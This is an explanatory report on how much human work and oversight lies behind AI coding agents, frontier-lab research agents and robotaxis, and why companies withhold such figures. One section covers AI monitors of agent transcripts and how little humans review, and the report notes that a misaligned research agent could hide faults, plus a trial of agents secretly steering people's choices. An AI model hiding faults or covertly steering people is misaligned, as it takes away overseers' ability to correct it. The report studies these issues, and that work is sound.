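OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026, when it added a setting called Auto-review to Codex that lets a second AI agent decide whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, where it needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

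Requests for human approval thus fell from 720 to three per 10,000 actions, while the work stayed the same. To compare the intervention rates of two agents, readers would need to know which setting each was using. The snapshot also covers only requests for approval, not the times users interrupted Codex or corrected it afterwards.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of Codex, used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating these estimates as a rough guide. They also measure the size of the task rather than the agent's independence, since a user can hand over eight hours' worth of work and then correct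 the agent every five minutes.

Johnston and colleagues also counted how many Codex agents each person ran at the same time. About two-thirds of customers never ran two at once during the week studied, but more than 10% of users ran three or more at once at some point each week. Nobody can closely follow three agents at once, so these counts are indirect evidence about how much people supervise them. The Next Web pointed out that every number in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product. The same caution applies to Anthropic's data on Claude Code.

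Microsoft's figures come from *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of computing demand that analysed about 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, from June 2026. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the agent initiated 87% of the calls to a language model and users initiated the rest. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes and included three user messages and 15 model calls.

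The 87% mostly reflects how many steps the software takes after each message, rather than how autonomous it is. If a user writes one message and the agent needs eight model calls to respond, the agent has initiated seven of the eight, or 87.5%, whether the user approved every step or was away. If the next version divided the same work into 16 calls, the agent's share would rise to 94% without any change in what the user did.

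### What the provider and the customer can't see

Almost all these figures describe coding tools whose developers also run the software customers use. Most of the business agents in the AI Agent Index run on another company's model, and no single company sees the whole process.

Suppose the invoice service from the first section runs on Claude through the API. When the software proposes a payment, Anthropic receives a request containing the invoice and the seller's instructions, and Claude returns a tool call to prepare the transfer. The bookkeeper then clicks in the seller's software to release the money, so Anthropic might record a tool call with no person involved, although the money can't move without her. If the request included an email from the supplier, Claude might mistake the supplier for someone supervising the agent and record that a person was involved.

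Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session and can't observe reviews that take place in a customer's own systems. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real or part of a test.

The bookkeeper sees the proposed payment, but she can't tell whether the model read the total on the first attempt or guessed it after three failures, or whether one of the seller's employees typed it in. Her own records may not show this either. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents in the Index give users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reach a limit.

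Knowledge about HubSpot's agents, for example, is divided among three companies. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the templates and the software that runs them, and the customer decides what triggers an agent and which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither the platform nor the business using it can fully see what the other contributes. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use an agent, and customers can't inspect the model. Any one company's statement about how autonomous the agent is would therefore depend partly on guesses about the others.

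Even with Claude Code, Anthropic can't always tell how much of the work people check. A programmer may let it work for an hour without approving anything, then send the result to a colleague who reads every line before it goes into use. Another programmer may put the same code straight onto a public website. Both sessions would appear in Anthropic's records as an hour of autonomous work.

The seller of the invoice service is best placed to measure the whole system. It could match its log of requests to Claude with the bookkeeper's clicks and its typists' entries to count the payments that went out without anyone's help. It still wouldn't know whether the bookkeeper had looked at each invoice before she clicked.

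## What AI laboratories report about agents doing their own research

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them to build the next ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Outsiders want to know how little of this work people still do, whereas Nate's investors needed to know how much people were doing. An agent with faulty goals that helps train or test the next model could pass the fault on or hide it, and people may not notice if they have stopped checking.

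Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. They say agents already do most of the work and monitoring, while people still set the overall direction and make the final decisions, such as whether to release a model.

System cards don't show how much research laboratories delegate to AI agents, because each card describes a single model at its public release. Delegation depends on how a laboratory organises its work, which can change between releases. Its staff may also be using models that the public doesn't have. Even excellent scores on research tasks would show only what a model can do, not how much the laboratory lets it do unchecked.

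It is also harder to guess whether a laboratory would be tempted to overstate or understate its automation. Nate had an obvious reason to understate human work, whereas a highly automated laboratory may impress investors but alarm regulators.

### Two companies and one task list

Epoch AI's researchers meant their task list to help with this kind of reporting. Its six categories follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. The researchers split a task if they expected AI to automate two parts of it at very different times. Laboratories could sort their agents' logs by task and publish the results in the same terms. The researchers warn that the list describes research as people do it now. Agents may not need to write summary memos for each other, for example, and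 they may make progress in ways that human researchers don't.

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each adopted part of the proposal. Anthropic uses the AL0 to AL5 scale with its own task list. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's task list but has not published automation levels.

### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading is AL4, where a person mainly supervises and approves. Claude was not fully autonomous (AL5) in any of the work that Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

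The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of AI contribution. The judge may miss the same things as the first Claude. Written records may also miss some of what people do, such as rejecting a bad idea in conversation.

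Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% may come from where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If much of the work was near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved many tasks into AL4 at once. Anthropic's figures for code rose earlier. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and more than 90% by November. But if an engineer directs the agent closely, the work is AL3 even when the agent writes nearly all the code.

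A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected to measuring any "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose Claude leads 10 of a laboratory's 100 tasks, and the laboratory then gives it 20 clean-up tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share rises from 10% to 25%, although people do as much work as before.

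At AL4 a person still approves the result, but that approval may not be very independent. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. This figure would be more informative if compared with how often people choose the same options unaided.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's best-known figure measures how long its agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up over all agents, including those that other agents start. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's follow-up under the same main title. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure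 into 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. The November figure comes to 45.6 hours, or about two agents running day and night for each person at work.

The ratio rises when agents take on more work, but also when they work more slowly or when one project uses many of them. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 110,000 agent-workdays, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In an imaginary organisation of 1,000 researchers who each work 20 days a month, this project alone would add about 5.5 to that month's ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the agents' work anyone checked.

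In the six months before OpenAI's September post, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November OpenAI reported that agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate depends heavily on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

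Epoch AI's list is useful here because a single overall rate would have hidden that difference. But a success rate doesn't measure how autonomous an agent is, since one that gets 79% of its checks right could be working alone or with an engineer reading every line.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the total. This is only weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An agent can recommend abandoning a line of research in one sentence, while the code to pursue it may run to thousands of lines. However, OpenAI states directly that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

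Some human work has disappeared in a way that agents' logs wouldn't show. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### How an average can hide one line of research

Two hypothetical laboratories each have 20 lines of research. Every line has five tasks of equal size, making 100 tasks per laboratory. The table shows the number of lines in which AI leads each task.

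| Task | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 0 | 1 |
| Design the experiment | 0 | 1 |
| Write the code | 20 | 20 |
| Run the experiment | 6 | 3 |
| Judge the result | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 26 |

Both laboratories would report that AI leads 26% of their work. In Laboratory A, people choose every question and judge every result, with at most some help from AI. In Laboratory B, AI may lead all five tasks in one line of research, with people doing little more than approving its output. If that research is about training methods, its results could shape the next model.

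Publishing the whole table wouldn't show whether AI led every task in any single line of research. The AI in Laboratory B might choose the question in one line, design the experiment in a second and judge the result in a third, with people directing the other steps each time, and the table would be identical. A laboratory also has to report which tasks AI led in each line. The reporting standard that Pistillo and colleagues propose includes a flag for lines in which AI leads every task.

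In February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development. In April the company published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but Anthropic described setting the direction as "the only meaningful role a human played". The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

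### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic uses two AI systems to monitor its agents, according to IT之家. One checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The other reads transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

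Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says that the second system flags one or two in every thousand. From that rate and the 100,000 flags a week, Pistillo and colleagues estimated that there are 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then review between one in a million and one in two million of them (0.0001% to 0.00005%). The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

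The total of 50 to 100 million transcripts is plausible. If 30,000 agents ran all week, each would have to produce a transcript every three to six minutes to reach it. A transcript is therefore probably a short piece of work, and one agent could produce dozens in an afternoon. People must review a larger share of projects than of transcripts, though that share is still tiny.

The estimate is easy to misread, partly because Pistillo and colleagues summarize it as people reviewing less than 0.01% of "internal AI agent activity". The 50 transcripts are those that reach human reviewers through the monitoring system, and don't include what an engineer reads while working with an agent or before accepting its code. Pistillo and colleagues also quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so people evidently still take part in many of them.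 But it has become extremely rare for a person other than the agent's own user to look at what it did.

Fifty reviews could be enough if the monitoring system reliably picked the 50 worst cases. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it does, and the company acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the steps in which AI summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them. The share that people review will also keep falling as the number of agents grows, even if reviewers do the same amount of work.

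Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the work of OpenAI's coding agents went to review. That share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but it describes an earlier period, and the two companies may divide agents' work into units of different sizes.

### Comparing the two companies

Both companies chose their own measures, calculated them from their own records and used AI to classify much of the data. Their headline figures can't be converted into each other. An organisation could reach 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday whether its agents do small jobs under constant direction or work alone for days.

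Anthropic and OpenAI define success differently. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, counting a session as successful only if the user had not needed to correct Claude. In its September data, OpenAI counted tasks as successful even if a person intervened. Anthropic's success rate therefore partly reflects how much human help Claude needed, but readers also need OpenAI's intervention rate to judge this for its agents.

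OpenAI and Anthropic now publish one measure in common, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's chart in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. Pretraining loss helps compare how capable the models are, but it doesn't show whether people or agents built them.

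OpenAI defends its choice of measures by saying the problem is new. It says the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, because it is unclear how it relates to research progress. Success rates could be more useful, it says, but are complex to develop and validate. It also says it has to protect security and proprietary information. Anthropic likewise warns that lines of code measure "quantity over quality", and that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

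These are good reasons for caution about how fast research is speeding up, but weaker reasons for saying little about human involvement, which is easier to observe than progress. OpenAI already classifies its agents' tasks and identifies when people intervened, so it has much of what it needs to estimate automation levels.

Anthropic says it publishes its figures so that the public, third parties and governments can see how fast AI is developing. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track publicly how close they are to AI that builds its own successors. In November, a California state agency recommended mandatory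 reporting similar to Anthropic's.

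## Why developers do not disclose: the arguments tested

Seven vehicle companies declined to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people help their cars. Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo gave their reasons in signed letters, so readers can test them against what else the companies have written. Motional and Zoox gave no reasons. Critics suspect other motives, mostly on indirect evidence. Markey's office, for example, accuses the companies of "hiding key information from the public" about how autonomous their cars are, but cites no internal document showing why they withheld it.

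### The figure as a trade secret

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is worth money because competitors don't have it. Waymo argued in its letter that its request rate would give rivals "deep insights" into its engineering progress, growth plans and customer service. May Mobility expected "substantial economic and competitive harm" if competitors used its internal figures. Tesla also cited its competitive position.

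The argument holds only if rivals could use the number. If they learned that a car requests help every 50 miles, they could estimate what Waymo spends on assistants per ride and use that to set their own prices or decide whether to enter a city, though they couldn't copy the car's software. Quarterly rates would also show how fast Waymo was improving.

However, Waymo has weakened its own case. Its letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information it can't release, but also gives the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet. Waymo had kept such numbers confidential until that week, according to *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Waymo released them two weeks after a senator asked.

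Other commercially useful figures are public too. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, studied how far California's robotaxis drive without passengers. The detailed reports were heavily redacted because the operators claimed confidentiality, but anyone could see the monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles. Operators earn nothing from empty miles, so a rival can use the monthly totals to help estimate an operator's costs.

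Waymo could reply that disclosing one figure doesn't oblige it to disclose another. A rival that knew both the staffing and the request rate could work out how busy the assistants are, and so how many more cars the same staff could serve. That is a good reason to withhold request rates by city and hour. An average for the whole fleet, published after a year's delay, would reveal much less, and none of the letters explains why a company couldn't release one.

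The argument also applies only to publication. Interiano offered Markey's staff a briefing that would protect Aurora's information. Tesla proposed discussing alternatives through "the appropriate channels", and Waymo objected to sharing data in a letter "without legal assurance of proper protections". Given these statements, a regulator could ask all three companies for the rate in confidence.

When a developer withholds a number as a "trade secret", outsiders can't tell whether the number is good or bad. Prosecutors allege that the founder of Nate, a shopping app, told his own staff that its automation rate was a trade secret when the rate was close to zero.

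### Whether help matters if the car makes the decisions

Waymo also told Markey that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" (automated driving system). Waymo argues that the car makes every driving decision, can reject advice, and usually resolves the problem before anyone responds, so the number of requests would reveal little about how well it drives.

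The school bus incident in Austin is a counterexample to part of this argument, because the car was acting on an assistant's wrong answer when it passed the bus. One mistake doesn't show a pattern, as Waymo's defenders could fairly respond. But people outside the company can't judge how serious the mistake was without the number that Waymo calls immaterial, because they can't tell whether assistants give a wrong answer once in a thousand requests or once in ten million.

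Waymo's two reasons are also in tension. The company described the withheld data as "trade secrets related to the performance of our ADS". But if the number of requests indicates little about the system's performance, rivals would learn little about that performance from it.

Both claims can be true if the figure is useless for judging safety but useful for estimating costs and staffing. It would then still be material to investors, and it would also interest a city that has to plan for the next power cut, when hundreds of cars may need help at the same time.

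### Companies that count differently

May Mobility gives a different reason in its letter. It argues that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

Past figures support this. *Remote Human Supervision May Be Required For Autonomous Vehicles* (GM Authority, 2022) reported that Cruise's cars relied on people for less than 1% of driving time in September 2022. Fourteen months later, Cruise's chief executive put the share at 2% to 4%. The later figure was for "complex urban environments", so Cruise may have moved to harder streets or changed what it counted, but a reader could conclude that the cars had become at least twice as dependent on people.

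Markey (2026) mentions a much larger discrepancy in a footnote in his letter to Waymo. In 2021 a former remote operator reportedly told Reuters that he had to "disengage" Waymo's driving system about 30 times a day. For all of 2020, Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for its test cars, over more than 600,000 miles.

Markey calls the explanation unclear. Definitions may account for much of the gap. In California's reports, a disengagement meant that the car left autonomous mode, so answering a car's question wouldn't have counted as one.

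A company can avoid much of this confusion by publishing its definition along with its number, as Cruise did when it explained what a session was. Even if companies count differently, one company's figures can be compared from year to year as long as it doesn't change its method. May Mobility also objected that its rate keeps changing as its technology improves. Most business figures change too, and companies deal with this by dating them.

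The industry could presumably also agree on what counts as one session of remote assistance, since companies have already agreed on what remote assistance is. In 2023 a consortium affiliated with SAE International published a best practice for it, and Aurora says it "led the charge" to define the terms, though Markey complains that the document covers little of what he asked about.

Waymo already publishes safety reports comparing its cars with human drivers, and the results depend on contestable choices about which drivers and crashes to include. It told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo could publish a similar report on remote assistance.

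### Cars that ask when in doubt

Publishing the rate might also penalise cars that request help out of caution. None of the seven companies made exactly this argument, but Waymo wrote that its cars request help even when they could confidently continue. In 2023, Gizmodo quoted a Cruise spokesperson who made a similar point, saying that cars often start a help session "proactively".

Suppose two fleets have equally skilled software, and each meets 100 confusing scenes in a week. Without help, the cars in either fleet would misjudge five of them. Fleet A requests help with all 100, and its assistants catch all five mistakes. Fleet B requests help with only 20, and its assistants catch three. Fleet B looks more autonomous because it makes a fifth as many requests, but it makes two mistakes on the road while Fleet A makes none. If customers or regulators rewarded low request rates, Fleet A's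 owner could improve its standing by making its cars less careful.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepted a version of this argument in April 2026, when it stopped requiring companies to report disengagements. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and that the replacement data should reflect real faults rather than "conservative safety practices". Commenters had asked for the change, partly to spare companies the work of reporting routine events.

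The DMV was judging the reports as a measure of safety. The request rate still helps show how much human work a service needs, because cars that request help as a precaution can keep as many assistants busy as cars that request it because they cannot interpret a situation. A company could also prevent the unfair comparison by publishing its cars' mistakes alongside their requests. In the example, readers would then see that Fleet B's cars request help less often but make more mistakes.

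The harder problem is that a figure's context may get lost. Cruise explained in 2023 that many of its human assistance sessions were precautionary, but CNBC's headline, *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), gave only their frequency. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, a commentary published at the time, argued that help a few times an hour had nothing to do with safety and didn't hurt the commercial case for robotaxis. Other companies may still have concluded from the coverage that explaining a figure doesn't protect the company that publishes it.

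### Security

Nuro wrote that publishing the details Markey wanted "could create security vulnerabilities". Those details included encryption protocols and how the companies check operators' identities, and caution about those is sensible. The request rate is different because it describes neither the network nor the people with access to it.

Several companies disclosed facts that would be more useful to an attacker than an annual average. Aurora and Tesla each named the two cities where their assistants work, and Waymo and Tesla described how staff log in. If those facts are safe to publish, it is hard to see how the average would be dangerous.

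Detailed figures on human assistance could help people disrupt a service. Activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Someone who knew when human assistants were busiest could choose that hour to block many cars at once. Like the trade-secret argument, this is a reason to withhold the rate of assistance by hour and district, but not the yearly total.

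### Investors and advertising

Critics often suspect that companies hide human work to look like software businesses. Suppose two companies each have sales of $10 million and spend $2 million on computing, but the second also spends $5 million on people who help the software. The first keeps $8 million and the second keeps $3 million. If sales and all costs triple, the gap grows from $5 million to $15 million. An investor should pay much more for the first company, so the second has a reason to be vague about its staff.

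The best evidence that companies act on this reason comes from the SEC's filings on Nate and the drive-through company Presto. The filings describe an investor and an analyst who cared how much of the work humans did. But the government accused both companies of misleading investors, so they are a poor guide to how companies generally behave.

The motive also fits Waymo badly. Waymo's figures for staff and rides work out at less than two minutes of paid assistants' time per ride, so a request rate could hardly reveal a large hidden labour cost. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that help was already so rare that reducing it further wouldn't save much. The motive is more plausible at a company with a few dozen cars, whose staff cost per ride is probably high and which may still need to raise money.

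Advertising could be another motive. Tesla told Markey that it runs a "fully autonomous" service, and Waymo used the same phrase throughout its letter. A figure such as "one request every 10 miles" would be awkward next to that phrase, even though SAE International's definitions allow such requests. Markey's office says Tesla's wording should be distrusted because its driver-assistance product, "Full Self-Driving", still needs constant human supervision. That is a reason to doubt Tesla's product names, but it isn't evidence of why seven companies withheld a number.

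Customers may also like knowing that people are involved. In the GM Authority article, a Cruise executive who was asked about removing people altogether replied that a human ready to help gave customers "peace of mind". A company that believed this would have less reason to hide its assistants, though it might still prefer not to say how often it needed them.

### Liability, regulation and secrecy agreements

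Admitting that people control a car could change which rules apply to it and who is responsible for a crash. The companies clearly care about the distinction between controlling a car and assisting it. Markey had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who need a federal licence. Waymo's head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison, saying that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer questions.

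Under California's new rules, whether a company must report an incident can depend on how the rules define its remote workers' jobs. The DMV changed its definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" to match SAE International's after companies complained that its proposals didn't fit industry standards. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes licensing, permit and training requirements covering both jobs. But a company must report an incident if a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a remote driver has to move it, while an incident in which a remote assistant's advice is enough to get the car moving again isn't reportable on that ground.

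This motive explains why the companies insist that their staff only advise, but it doesn't explain why they withhold how often staff help, which has no effect on a car's SAE level. Tesla's letter is also evidence against the motive. Tesla admitted that its staff can drive the cars, which is the legally riskier fact, and still left out how often they help.

A company might worry that disclosing a high rate would help an injured person argue in court that its staff shared responsibility for a crash. The worry would be reasonable, since Markey's letter describes liability as unresolved when a car crashes while a drunk assistant is on duty. None of the letters mentions this worry.

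Confidentiality agreements could keep assistants from revealing information their employers don't disclose. Zoox told Markey that its assistants have confidentiality obligations, which it says protect privacy and security. Waymo oversees its assistants in the Philippines partly through outside vendors, whose contracts aren't public.

Such agreements may explain why outsiders so rarely hear from the people who do this work, but not why a company itself stays silent, because it is free to publish what it forbids its staff to disclose. They also don't stop every leak, since The New York Times still published figures on Cruise.

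### Companies that never counted

Sometimes a developer has nothing to disclose because it never measured how much human work its system needs. This could be true when a software agent runs in a customer's own systems, where the developer can't see who checks the work, or when a start-up's staff fix problems as they come up and keep no record.

This argument doesn't fit the vehicle companies, because all seven told Markey that they log remote assistance. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the software, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and takes robotaxis out of service if they can't keep up.

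A company might not know what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which Markey also asked. It could have every session on file without having sorted them that way. To do so, it would have to decide, for example, whether an assistant who approves the car's own plan has changed anything. But no company gave this as its reason for not disclosing.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published the unravelling argument. They showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it will all disclose its quality, even if no law requires it.

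Imagine many companies whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers will pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If every company is silent, buyers assume the average and pay $50. A company with a quality of 90 gains by publishing its score and charging $90, and every other company above 50 gains by publishing too. Buyers then know that any silent company is no better than 50, so they expect an average of 25 and pay $25. Companies between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, which lowers the price for the rest again. This continues until every company with a score above 0 has a reason to publish, and buyers assume that any silent company scores 0.

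The result changes if disclosure is costly, perhaps because rivals learn from it. Let the cost be c, and suppose that companies below some threshold T stay silent. Their average quality is T/2, so that is what buyers pay them. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

| Cost of disclosing (c) | Companies that stay silent | Price buyers pay a silent company |
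|---|---|---|
| $0 | None above 0 | $0 |
| $10 | Those below 20 | $10 |
| $30 | Those below 60 | $30 |
| $50 | All | $50 |

If publishing costs $10, a company with a quality of 60 would keep $50 by publishing and get only $10 by staying silent, so it publishes. If publishing costs $50, even a perfect company would keep only $50, which it could get by staying silent. Buyers then learn nothing from a company's silence, because the best and worst companies all stay silent.

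The trade secret argument is that c, the cost of disclosure, is large, and we can use the model to estimate roughly how large it would have to be to explain the silence. If seven companies' scores were independent and c were $10, the chance that all seven scored below 20 and so stayed silent would be about 1 in 78,000. The chance rises to about 3% if c is $30, and to 21% if it is $40. Silence from all seven is therefore surprising unless disclosure costs about two-fifths of the difference in value between the worst company and the best. Releasing one average number is unlikely to do that much competitive harm.

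These odds shouldn't be taken literally, because the even spread of quality is invented and real companies watch what their rivals publish. But they are a reason to think that competitive harm isn't the whole explanation and that some other assumption of the argument fails.

### When silence survives

The argument assumes that buyers will notice a figure is missing and wonder why, but they may not. Markey's office says the public generally doesn't know that driverless cars have human helpers, and people who have never heard of remote assistants can't be suspicious of a company for not publishing figures about them.

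If no buyer draws the inference, buyers pay every silent company $50. At a disclosure cost of $10, only companies above 60 gain by publishing. The threshold is the same in the table's third row, where every buyer draws the inference and disclosure costs $30. An observer who saw only which companies were silent couldn't tell whether buyers were missing the inference or disclosure was expensive.

Buyers may also be unsure whether a company has the figure. Suppose disclosure is free, but half of all companies have never measured their quality. Buyers then can't assume the worst about a silent company, because it may not know its own score. Companies with a score below about 41 can therefore stay silent, because buyers will pay them about $41 anyway. This explanation fits some start-ups and makers of software agents, but the seven letters show that the vehicle companies keep records.

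Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which figures are good. *Silence is Safest* (2018), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains why a company may keep quiet when it is unsure what its audience wants. An investor in a robotaxi company may welcome one request for help every 1,000 miles as a sign of low costs, while a nervous passenger or a safety regulator may wonder whether the car requests help often enough. A high rate would reassure some passengers and regulators but worry investors. If the company can't predict which reaction will matter more, no figure is clearly safe to publish.

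Finally, the argument assumes that companies can prove what they disclose. A company with an excellent request rate gains little by publishing it if readers can't check it, because a company with a poor rate could publish the same number. The problem is worse where "request", "session" and "intervention" have no fixed meaning, because a company could define them to get a flattering rate without lying.

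### What the seven silences show

The seven companies' silence is evidence only that none of them expected to gain by disclosing its figure, not that every figure is terrible. They can't all be the worst, and when a whole industry is silent, the best guess about any one company is the industry average.

Waymo's release of its staffing numbers on 17 February 2026 was a small test of the unravelling argument. Waymo's ratio of cars to assistants looked good, so if the argument held, the company with the next best ratio should then have published its own. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox wrote to Markey on 3 March, and Tesla did on 26 March, but none of them gave a ratio. One innocent explanation is that keeping assistants on standby makes a small fleet's ratio look bad, however good its software is.

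Ignorance is the weakest explanation for the seven companies' failure to disclose. Security concerns and secrecy agreements also do little to explain why they would withhold a fleet-wide average. Fear of an unfair comparison fits well, as does the difficulty of pleasing investors, passengers and regulators with the same number. But a company that was simply embarrassed by its rate could give all the same reasons, so the letters alone can't show whether a refusal is principled or just convenient, though the companies' later behaviour could.

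| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors would benefit | The company gives a regulator the rate in confidence, or publishes it once it is several years old | The company refuses to do either |
| Companies count differently | Companies publish soon after agreeing on a definition | They agree on a definition and remain silent |
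| The rate penalises caution | The company publishes requests together with its cars' mistakes | It withholds both |
| The rate would put off investors | Documents for investors omit the rate or give a more flattering version | Investors already receive the same rate in confidence |
| Liability | Companies publish once the law settles who is responsible for bad advice | The law settles it and they remain silent |
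| Buyers don't notice the silence | Customers will pay less once someone points out the missing figure | Pointing it out changes nothing |

The easiest of these tests is to ask companies for old data. Rivals would learn little about a company's present software or costs from its average for 2023, so a company worried mainly about competition should be fairly willing to release it. A company worried about how the public would react to any figure would have almost as much reason to withhold the old average as a current one.

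Compulsory reporting would reveal the rates but only partly explain why companies had withheld them. Low rates would make embarrassment a less likely motive, since the companies would have been withholding good news. If the rates were high, a company could still say it had been protecting a trade secret, and the rates alone couldn't disprove that.

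## What the law makes companies disclose

Laws can ban false claims about human involvement, make sellers tell users about it, or make companies report it to a regulator. As of early December 2026, no major American, British or EU rule appears to require the operator of a commercial AI product to publish how often people help it. California came closest when, for a decade, it published counts of how often test drivers took over from self-driving cars, but it dropped the reporting requirement in April 2026.

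### Lies, half-truths and silence

The main American rule against misleading investors is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It forbids companies from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or from leaving out a material fact if that makes their other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this part of the rule prohibits half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing about a subject. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

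The SEC could act if the seller of the invoice service told investors that its software reads customers' invoices when typists enter half of them, because that is a half-truth. But Rule 10b-5 doesn't require the seller to disclose who reads the invoices if it says only that it processes them for 50 cents each.

Companies with publicly traded shares must also state how many people they employ, if that is material to understanding the business, and their accounts show what it costs to provide the service. An investor might notice from these that a supposed software company has the costs of a business that relies on human labour. But the headcount can leave out workers employed by a contractor, and the accounts may combine their pay with the cost of computing. A private start-up, as Nate was, doesn't have to file these reports.

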